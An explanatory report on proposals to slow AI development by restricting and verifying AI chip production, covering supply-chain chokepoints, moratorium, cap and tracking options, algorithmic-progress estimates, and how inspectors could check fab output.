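# Monitoring and restricting AI chip manufacturing as a way to halt AI development

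## The proposal and the chip supply chain

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on AI chips. These are data-centre processors designed for large AI models, with many units that multiply matrices (the arithmetic at the core of machine learning) and a large amount of very fast memory. Only a few firms can make them, so some researchers have proposed that governments halt or slow AI development by limiting production of these chips. Whether that could work depends on how much of the supply chain governments could control and whether each government could verify that the others were complying.

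Barnett, Scher and Abecassis set out the problem in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper for a machine-learning workshop in July 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI until someone knows how to build it safely. The case for targeting hardware is older. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the inputs to AI training by detectability (how easily outsiders can detect them) and concentration (how few firms supply them). It rates computing power high on both and data low on both. Algorithms, which can be sent by email, rate low on detectability and medium on concentration.

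Governments could limit production in several ways. A production moratorium would stop all manufacture of new AI chips, and a production cap would allow an agreed number in a given period. A third option is to permit only inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new frontier ones. None of these rules affects the installed stock, meaning the AI chips that already exist when the rule takes effect. Nor do they stop algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's own full draft treaty, is less strict about manufacturing. It would let production continue and track every new chip into a monitored data centre.

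### From design to server

Nvidia, the American market leader, designs AI chips and hires other firms to make them, as do Google, AMD and Amazon. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* credits Nvidia with about 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest suppliers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of these, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. Older figures that give Nvidia more than 90% count only graphics processors for data centres, so they leave out Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. Chip designers depend on specialised software, and three firms hold 74% of the market for it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply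 chain.

The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A wafer for advanced chips is a disc 300 millimetres across and yields dozens of usable pieces for AI chips. Barnett and colleagues list wafers among the materials governments could restrict. But every kind of chip needs wafers, so a shortage would hurt carmakers and phone makers as well as AI companies.

The fab then prints circuit patterns onto the wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, down from 380 the year before, while its total sales rose from €28.3 billion to €32.7 billion. heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes the drop in units to a shift towards more complex EUV models, and names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix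 and Micron as buyers. It also reports that in the first quarter of 2026, EUV machines brought in two-thirds of ASML's revenue from new and refurbished systems, and memory makers accounted for half of that revenue. A limit on EUV machines would therefore affect memory factories as well as the fabs that make processors.

Wafers are cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic. Samsung and Intel are far behind, although Samsung has won part of the work on Tesla's next AI chips. Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and label it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 8% of its wafer revenue from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, Newtalk). At advanced nodes,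 typically between 50% and 85% of dies pass testing, and the large dies used in AI chips fail more often.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data, is made in separate factories. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%; a year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The amount of HBM per chip has grown from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 288 in its B300, and HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63% of what the four big American designers spent on components, while logic dies made up 13–14%.

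Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one AI chip. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does about 90% of this work. Its capacity grew from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Demand still exceeds that capacity, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) names SPIL, Amkor and Intel as firms taking the excess orders.

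Final assembly and testing follow packaging. A finished logic wafer takes about ten weeks to become a shipped chip. Contract manufacturers then build the chips into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as the contractors Nvidia identifies in its annual report.

A standard index of market concentration adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* puts chip-design software at 2,030, HBM at 4,174, advanced packaging at 8,100 and EUV lithography at about 10,000. These scores change over time. For example, Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that HBM's score fell from about 4,800 to about 3,900 in the year to mid-2026, as Samsung caught up.

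### Which limits would hit AI and little else

The index shows how few firms a government would have to deal with, but not how much of their output goes into AI chips. That share varies greatly between steps. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies (3 to 5 nm).

Epoch has since revised the figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the four designers accounted for about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of advanced logic in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May, gives about 11% for logic. No company publishes the true number, so a difference of a point or two matters little. Epoch estimates supply by dividing TSMC's revenue at each node by an estimated price per wafer. It estimates demand by inferring the number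 of chips sold from company revenues and dividing by the number of good chips per wafer, after losses in fabrication and packaging. Errors in prices or yields directly affect the results. The memory figure has some outside support, because TrendForce's separate estimates for the same four companies add up to 95%. All these numbers slightly understate AI's total share, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does not track Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and several smaller designers.

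The gap exists because phones, personal computers and network equipment all need advanced logic, while hardly anything except AI chips needs HBM or CoWoS. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined.

A limit on HBM production would reduce the number of AI chips more reliably than a limit on advanced logic. If an agreement had halved the world's output of HBM in the last quarter of 2025, when the four designers were taking 97% of it, nearly all of the cut would have come out of AI chip production. If it had halved advanced logic instead, the four might still have bought every wafer they wanted, because they needed only about a tenth of the supply and could pay more than phone makers. The phone industry would then have absorbed the shortage. A general cut in logic output would have had to approach 90% before it was certain to reduce the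 number of AI chips. For a smaller cut to do so, the rule would have to single out AI designs, and someone would have to check the designs that fabs were making.

That contrast is weakening. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and modelled 86% for 2027. Their count covers only one node and includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, so the gap between their 60% and Epoch's 12% doesn't show that AI's share has risen fivefold. But the share is clearly rising, since Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm. Some 3 nm capacity could still be moved from phones to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the wafers planned for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if the memory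 and packaging could be found.

An inspector enforcing a limit on HBM could not tell from the size of a memory plant how much HBM it makes, because manufacturers can shift capacity between HBM and ordinary computer memory, which uses about a third as much wafer area per gigabyte. The same flexibility would reduce the companies' losses under a limit, since they could make ordinary memory instead. Chiam and colleagues report that during the 2026 memory shortage, profit margins on ordinary memory approached or passed those on HBM.

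### Five measures on chip manufacturing

Barnett and colleagues list five things that governments could do about chip factories, and grade how ready the technology is for each.

| Measure | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for new fabs | Surveillance of industrial construction to find new plants for advanced AI chips | High |
| Control equipment and materials | Restricting access to EUV machines, silicon wafers and other inputs | Medium |
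| Inspect fabs | Surveillance and site visits, for example to confirm that a plant stays under a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs | Medium |
| Verifiably shut fabs down | Deactivating particular plants, with satellite images and electricity monitoring as proof | High |
| Verify hardware-enabled mechanisms | Confirming that new chips contain the required built-in controls | Low |

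"High" means that there are no technological obstacles to a measure. "Medium" means that implementing it would take significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists and important aspects are still undefined. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that could confirm its location to an authority or enforce rules on its use. The authors describe their grades as "preliminary best estimates", which they based on their own judgement without running trials. The scale covers only technology. The shutdown is graded "high" because satellites and electricity meters can show that a fab has stopped operating, but the grade doesn't take into account whether Taiwan would ever agree to a shutdown.

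Blunt rules are graded as easier to verify than selective ones, a pattern that is not noted in the paper. Both "high" grades go to measures that can be verified by checking whether a factory exists or is running. Measures that let a fab keep running under conditions, such as a cap on the number of chips, a list of permitted designs, or required controls built into the chips, are graded medium or low. Blunt rules also cost the rest of the economy the most.

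Several terms used here come from arms control. A declared fab is one that its state has reported and opened to monitoring; any other fab is undeclared. Inspections cover declared fabs, and watching for construction is meant to expose undeclared ones. How early a warning has to come depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state that starts to break the agreement would need to get a useful number of AI chips. If production continues, governments also need a chain of custody, a documented record of every transfer of a component from factory to data centre. Chain-of-custody schemes are more popular than inspections or caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which six include tracking of chip production, three include inspections of fabs, and two include caps.

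### How many sites?

MIRI's publications differ on how many factories would need monitoring. Barnett and colleagues write of "dozens of highly advanced chip fabs". Later notes to a model treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, say that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs in only "two or three manufacturing plants". Neither text names the plants. Both counts can be right, because the first covers advanced chip fabs in general and the second covers only the TSMC plants that use this family of processes. However, inspecting dozens of sites would be a much larger task than inspecting two or three.

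The smaller number is also becoming outdated. A treaty that listed only the 5 nm plants would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are still expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, but miss the newer chips made at 3 nm. Part of AMD's MI400 series is already moving to 2 nm. Packaging is spreading to more suppliers too, as Google and Amazon adopt Intel's alternative to CoWoS for some of their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still count only a "handful" of fabs, packaging facilities, HBM producers and EUV suppliers worldwide, which they consider few enough to make halting production technically feasible. They set aside commercial and sovereignty objections.

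Most of the uncertainty comes from the definition of an AI chip. The treaty notes define one by its large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components, which excludes phone chips even when they come from the same fab. Under that definition, the three HBM makers and the packaging plants are the natural places to count output. The definition also excludes gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude these too, but leave open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. If so, monitoring would have to cover much of the advanced chip industry, because watching memory and packaging would no longer be enough. A rule based on HBM would also give designers a reason to build AI chips with another kind of memory. The notes acknowledge that chip designs will change and present their definition only as a description of current chips.

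## Production rules and how far each would slow AI

Researchers have proposed four kinds of rule: a moratorium, a cap, a ban on chips that can train new models, and continued production with every chip tracked. The rules differ in which new chips factories may make and in what happens to chips already installed.

Barnett and colleagues sketch a Chip Production Moratorium under which rival states would only have to confirm that no cutting-edge chips were leaving the factories. They think each state could do this easily and independently, and that a state could impose the halt unilaterally as a last resort. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for the same rule on the grounds that papers and code spread freely and data centres are easy to hide, which leaves fabs as the only physical choke point. Some campaigners want to go further and dismantle the fabs,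 the EUV machines and the existing chips, which would shrink the installed stock rather than only stop its growth, as a moratorium would.

A production cap is milder, and its effect depends on its level. If the installed stock has been growing 3.2-fold a year, about 69% of it was made in the past year. Capping production at that year's output would let the stock grow to 4.4 times its starting size after five years, instead of more than 300 times. The cap would have to count computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would lead designers to make each chip more powerful.

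The Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, proposed a more selective ban called a "hardwired pause" in October 2026. Under the group's definition, quoted in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026), factories would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead, and governments would phase out most or all of the older stock over time. Stealing the new chips would not get around the rule, because the limit is built into them. Barnett and colleagues grade such hardware "medium" for readiness, so it still needs significant engineering work.

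The group considered a scenario in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that someone would detect defections in reasonable time. It concluded that a pause of at least a decade would then be feasible, for two reasons. The chip supply chain is concentrated and very hard to bypass, and an evader who wanted to advance the frontier significantly would need a large share of the world's computing capacity for months or years. Krueger (2026), a co-author, writes in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that the team had 26 researchers and estimated that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

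Under the last kind of rule, factories keep making AI chips and governments track them. Scher and colleagues propose this in Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement. According to the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, member states would normally approve chip sales to one another but would be stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. An AI chip lasts only a few years, while a fab can make chips for much longer. Non-members could buy neither, which gives them a reason to join. The notes keep a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a general halt as the worst case, and describe first halting production only at fabs that inspectors cannot track.

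*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, also keeps the factories running. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, but in the scenario's recommended path, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to approach it slowly and in the open, and it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and either government could eventually halt the chips remotely. The AI Futures Project does not regard MIRI's agreement as a rival. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown, and names both Plan A and MIRI's draft as possible deals.

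### Does progress need more chips?

The case for a moratorium rests on four premises: AI progress needs ever more chips, the existing chips are too few to produce dangerous AI, governments can stop production, and better algorithms will not make up for the lack of new chips. The third is a matter of inspection and politics, while the others concern how AI advances.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes AI progress to better chips, more chips and better algorithms. A moratorium on chip manufacturing would stop the first two, since nobody could make more chips or produce new designs. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, reported in May that chip manufacturing was becoming the tightest constraint on further expansion. In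 2024 and 2025, that constraint had usually been electricity for data centres. Cutting chip output would now slow the build-out directly, whereas a modest cut might have changed little when electricity was the bottleneck.

AI progress could continue under a moratorium, which does not restrict work on better algorithms. Researchers could keep looking for them with the chips they already have.

### Is the installed stock too small?

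In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the hardware for dangerous AI "may not yet have been built", and that a moratorium's effectiveness depends on how soon governments enact it. At Epoch's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock of AI computing power would have grown more than fivefold between then and December 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That total includes chips that have since failed, but it would double about every seven months at the same rate, so the figure soon goes out of date.

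Counting chips cannot settle whether the existing supply is too small to build dangerous AI, because nobody knows how much hardware that would require. The premise that it is too small has certainly become weaker with each month of production. A moratorium also leaves governments to track the chips that companies have already sold, which *The Closing Window* (2026) rates as considerably harder than tracking new production.

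Production rules also take effect slowly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting how AI companies use their computing power, with no more than 15% going to research to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a year. In their example of a company's accounts, this research takes up 64% of computing power, so the cap would immediately cut it about fourfold. A moratorium would need about fifteen months to hold back as much growth.

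### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

Researchers define effective compute as computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If computing power grows by a factor of *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*, effective compute grows by a factor of *c* × *a*. The two contributions add on a logarithmic scale, so the share of growth that would remain if chip production halted is log *a* / (log *c* + log *a*).

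For *c*, Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast of tenfold growth in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, apparently the source, projects slower growth of tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Epoch's estimate for the years since 2022 is close to the higher figure, so 3.2 is a reasonable value.

The value of *a* matters more. Stopping chip growth leaves about 49% of the growth in effective compute if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 78% if they improve 60-fold. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports that each year the price of running AI models falls about 40-fold, while the price of a given amount of chip performance falls only 30%. This is only a hint that algorithms might improve well over threefold a year, because the figure covers running models rather than training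 them, and prices also reflect competition.

The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take at these rates. The last two rows each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock grows 3.2-fold a year | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Chip stock stays constant | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
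| No new chips, and a fifth of the stock fails each year | 7.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Chip stock stays constant, and algorithmic progress halves on a log scale | 12.6 years | 3.4 years |

At the slower rate, a moratorium doubles the time. At the faster one it buys less than five months.

The bottom row covers the possibility that algorithmic progress needs chips. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and some methods help only in large training runs. They could still experiment at today's scale with the chips already installed, but not at larger scales. How much progress would be lost is unknown, so the halving is only an illustration. At the slower rate, however, halving progress adds more delay than the halt in chip growth does by itself.

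Few chips would wear out in the first years after a halt. In a stock that has grown 3.2-fold a year, about 90% of the chips are less than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, about 90% would still work three years after a halt, and nearly all of those would fail in the following two years. In practice the decline would be more gradual. Companies would probably also keep old chips running for longer, because they retire chips partly because better ones are on sale.

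Barnett and colleagues say that control of existing chips and limits on algorithmic research "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". They offer no calculation, and the claim needs strong assumptions. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would become about 3.5 billion times more efficient in 20 years, so a delay that long would require existing chips to fall short of what dangerous AI needs by at least that factor. If the shortfall were a thousandfold, algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 1.4-fold a year. That could happen if research depends heavily on growing hardware or if existing methods run into a limit, but nobody has shown that either is true. A delay of several years is easier to defend, and a delay of decades would probably require the extra controls that Barnett and colleagues call "helpful extensions".

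The ten-year hardwired pause faces the same problem, even though it also removes old training chips. A project that would need 15 million H100-equivalents today would need only about 250 after ten years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms. If the pause halved algorithmic progress on a log scale, the project would still need about 60,000. The working group makes an exception for an "unforeseen methodological breakthrough", but steady improvement would weaken its argument even without a breakthrough.

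### AI systems that do AI research

The table assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate after the halt. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt this. Existing models already help researchers fine-tune systems, improve training and explore new ideas, so each generation speeds up work on the next. The more capable AI is when a pause begins, the less time a rule-breaker would need to cover the remaining distance. Under a moratorium, companies could continue this AI-assisted research by assigning more of their installed chips to it. The objection is stronger in one respect under a hardwired pause, because factories would keep adding chips that run existing models, and more copies of those models could then work on algorithms.

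Supporters of a hardwired pause can reply that the new chips would run only approved models, and that regulators need not approve a model that does AI research. Barnett and colleagues list a similar rule, a ban on accelerating AI research written into the specifications that govern models' behaviour, and grade it "high" for readiness. But writing such a ban is easier than making sure that a model recognises every request it covers, because an algorithm can look like ordinary mathematics or software engineering. A better defence is that AI research needs experiments, and researchers would lose the means of testing what the models proposed as old training chips disappeared.

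### "Dry tinder"

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that continued chip production would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. It compares the chips that would accumulate under Plan A to flammable buildings put up to study a fire. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030 while the chip stock keeps growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Forbidden algorithms would also accumulate, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and a defector could use them all at once.

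Plan A would deter defection by threatening to destroy a defector's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within the rival's reach, and the chips would stop working without regular messages from the other side. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation quickly enough, because a delay of a few days might be fatal. It doubts even more that they would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and it would also have to attack fabs, or the defector could soon rebuild.

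Forethought's alternative is to ban the construction of computing capacity and fabs, and let AI improve slowly through software. One drawback is that progress through software may favour models whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas more hardware lets developers build capable models that reason in readable text. Another is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but prefers to begin with the construction ban because governments could lift it later. Persuading them to demolish data centres they had already built would be much harder.

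How much the extra hardware matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra hardware might cause one.

It also depends on how risk changes with speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while computing power keeps growing. In the model's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk during the wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards, because the laboratory catches up and spends less time at dangerous levels of capability. A pause that starts later than about month 13 raises total risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to speed. If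 it rises faster, rapid catch-up could add risk, as Forethought fears. A production moratorium would avoid most of the hardware build-up, though unused algorithms could still accumulate.

### What the rules would cost

A full ban has the highest economic cost. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. A ban would leave much of that investment without a purpose. Existing services could keep running on chips already installed, but they could not grow much and would shrink as those chips failed. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It give the lost value of AI applications outside research as the main reason for letting production continue.

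Krueger argues that a hardwired pause would avoid "tanking the U.S. economy", since companies could keep buying chips to run approved models. This depends on how soon designers could supply inference-only chips and how well those chips performed. If production of training-capable chips stopped before the replacements were ready, the economy would temporarily feel the effects of a full ban.

Tracking would be much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, less than prices normally fall in a year. The post answers critics who called the plan a global surveillance state by comparing it with American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. It suggests that the AI chip industry would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.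 The author's own estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert estimated one from the 20th to the 95th.

Some restrictions would also affect people outside the industry. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and Astral Codex Ten accepts this as a real loss of freedom. Phones and laptops would stay unrestricted at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no state could do in secret. But if production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would consider tradable production limits or a redesign that made the chips useless for training AI.

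## Checking what known factories make

At a declared fab, inspectors might have to confirm that the plant is shut, that it makes no AI chips, or that it makes only the number or design of chips its owner reported. Each of these claims is harder to check than the one before. Whether rival states could easily verify a production moratorium, as Barnett and colleagues think they could, depends on which claim they would have to check. If governments closed every advanced fab, satellites and electricity meters would provide most of the evidence. If they banned only AI chips, the same fabs would keep making phone processors, and inspectors would have to go inside. Scher and colleagues accept that even a complete ban on new AI chips would need some monitoring of fabs, to confirm that they make only other chips or have closed for good.

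### A fab that is shut

Analysts would compare new satellite images of the site with images from before the closure. A working fab gives off heat and takes regular deliveries of gases and chemicals. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list visual and thermal imaging among the methods a country can use without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate satellite images "high" for feasibility and think governments could have a system in place within a year. They warn that satellites may fail to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. That matters less at a known fab, where analysts only need to tell whether it is running.

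Electricity readings are hard to interpret because an owner who hopes to reopen a fab will keep filtering and cooling the air in its clean rooms, which takes a large share of the fab's normal power. A mothballed fab could therefore look much like one running at low output, and on-site generators could hide some of the consumption. A visit would show whether the fab was making chips. Inspectors could also put tamper-evident seals on the lithography machines, like the numbered seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material. Later visits would reveal whether the owner had moved any machines to another site, which a meter at the old fab could not detect.

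### A fab that makes no AI chips

Phone processors and AI chips can come off the same production line, so inspectors have to look at the product. Die size is the easiest clue. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI dies, but more than 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, and a camera could show the difference. A designer could get around this check by splitting an AI processor into smaller dies and joining them during packaging.

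The other clues are the HBM and the matrix-multiply units. The matrix units are part of the logic die, so an inspector at the fab would have to study the design or examine a sample of the silicon. Phone processors have some matrix units too, so the test would be how much of the die they fill. Inspectors would look for HBM at the packaging plant, because it is not attached to the logic die until then. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors take sample chips partway through production to check for required hardware controls. Inspectors could use the same samples to look for forbidden designs.

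A complete ban is easier to check than a cap. Under a ban, no packaging plant should be joining high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to large logic dies, so a single chip that combined them would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to estimate yields. They would still need access to the fabs, because a fab could make AI dies and store them until the agreement collapsed.

Scher and Thiergart describe a system of inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits at working fabs. They rate its feasibility "high" and expect it to take less than a year to set up, whereas Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections "medium". The ratings differ mostly because Barnett and colleagues count significant effort against a method, while Scher and Thiergart ask whether any major technological hurdle remains. They treat work by thousands of people as easy and assume political will like that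 in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

A moratorium covering only AI chips therefore looks feasible to verify, but rival states would need the host country's permission to enter its fabs and packaging plants.

### A fab that makes only what it declared

To enforce a production cap, inspectors must count the chips a fab makes. Wasil and colleagues point out that inspectors could estimate the most a fab can make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, but this gives only a loose upper limit. Suppose that a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large dies on each, that 70% of the dies work, and that each AI chip needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM. Each month the fab makes 420,000 working dies, enough for 210,000 chips, which need 1.68 million HBM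 stacks. An inspector who knew only the number of wafers and the usual range of yields, 50% to 85%, could put the monthly output anywhere between 150,000 and 255,000 chips.

A dishonest owner could exploit that uncertainty by reporting a yield of 65%:

| Per month | True output (70% yield) | Reported output (65% yield) | Missing from the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working dies | 420,000 | 390,000 | 30,000 |
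| AI chips | 210,000 | 195,000 | 15,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,680,000 | 1,560,000 | 120,000 |

Over a year, 180,000 chips would go missing, and a yield of 65% would not look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. The chips hidden in one month would be enough for three such sites.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes several ways to catch a fab that under-reports its output. Inspectors could install instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, check the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and monitor its gates around the clock for undeclared shipments. To find extra machines hidden inside a declared building, inspectors would compare the building with its plans, look for secret rooms, and monitor the companies that sell the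 machines.

A false yield figure would get past some of these checks, because the instruments would record the right number of wafers and purchases of materials would match. The false data would be in the test results, so inspectors would need to see those results or count the rejected dies. At a true yield of 70%, the fab has 180,000 rejects a month. If it claims 65%, it should have 210,000, so if it were required to keep its rejects, inspectors would find 30,000 missing. Baker also describes inspections of the sites where companies destroy old chips, because an owner might falsely report having melted them.

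Packaging and memory plants provide another check, because the hidden dies are no use for large AI models until someone joins them to HBM. If memory makers reported shipping 1.68 million stacks and the declared chips accounted for only 1.56 million, inspectors would know that 120,000 were missing. To hide the gap, the memory makers would have to falsify their own figures, or the packaging plant would have to claim to have ruined the missing stacks.

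The memory count is especially valuable because it comes from companies other than TSMC. TSMC makes most advanced logic dies and also does most of the packaging, so its fab and packaging records are not independent. The leading memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so falsifying the memory count along with TSMC's records would require companies in two countries to cooperate. The check would be much weaker in a country whose own firms made all the parts.

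### Chip identifiers and TSMC's record

An accurate count at the factory is little help if chips disappear on their way to the data centre. A chain of custody would track them using the identifier that a fab burns into each die during testing, which typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. The packaging plant would record which dies went into each chip, the server maker would record which chips went into each server, and the data centre would confirm their arrival. Each company could add a cryptographic signature when it passed a part on, so that inspectors could see who last had a missing chip.

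Inspectors can read an identifier through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 1% of the chips listed at a large data centre had gone elsewhere, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But sampling from a list cannot reveal chips that were never on it, such as the 15,000 hidden by a false yield figure.

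In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its record of chip identifiers by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it. Software would turn each identifier into a short code called a hash, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash was left. TSMC would publish only that final hash. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the record would no longer produce the published hash. TSMC could prove to an inspector that a chip was in a record of a million by showing only that chip's entry and about 20 intermediate hashes. Web browsers already rely on the same method to detect fraudulent website certificates.

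The commitment would cost almost nothing and would keep the identifiers private. TSMC could publish a new hash for each batch without revealing the batch's size. This would mainly protect against insiders, such as someone helping smugglers who might delete diverted chips from the database. It would also protect against a government that might later pressure TSMC to alter its past records. A chip whose identifier was missing from the record would also be strong evidence of secret production.

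But the commitment would not show where any chip went or whether the record was complete. If TSMC left 15,000 chips out of the record before publishing the hash, the hash would still match the false record. nacicankaya considers this scenario contrived, because TSMC would have had to start hiding chips before governments had much reason to want secret production. That argument is good for chips already made but weaker for chips made under a cap, when the motive for hiding them would be obvious. The proposal also depends on TSMC having kept a full record, which nacicankaya infers from normal industry practice.

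### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

The closest real test of these methods came when TSMC unknowingly made dies for Huawei, which American export controls barred it from supplying. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. American officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies.

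TSMC could have missed the violation even with a perfect count of these dies, because it was wrong about who they were for and what they would be used in. A chain of custody might have revealed the diversion if it had extended to the finished servers. The teardown exposed it only after Huawei had the chips.

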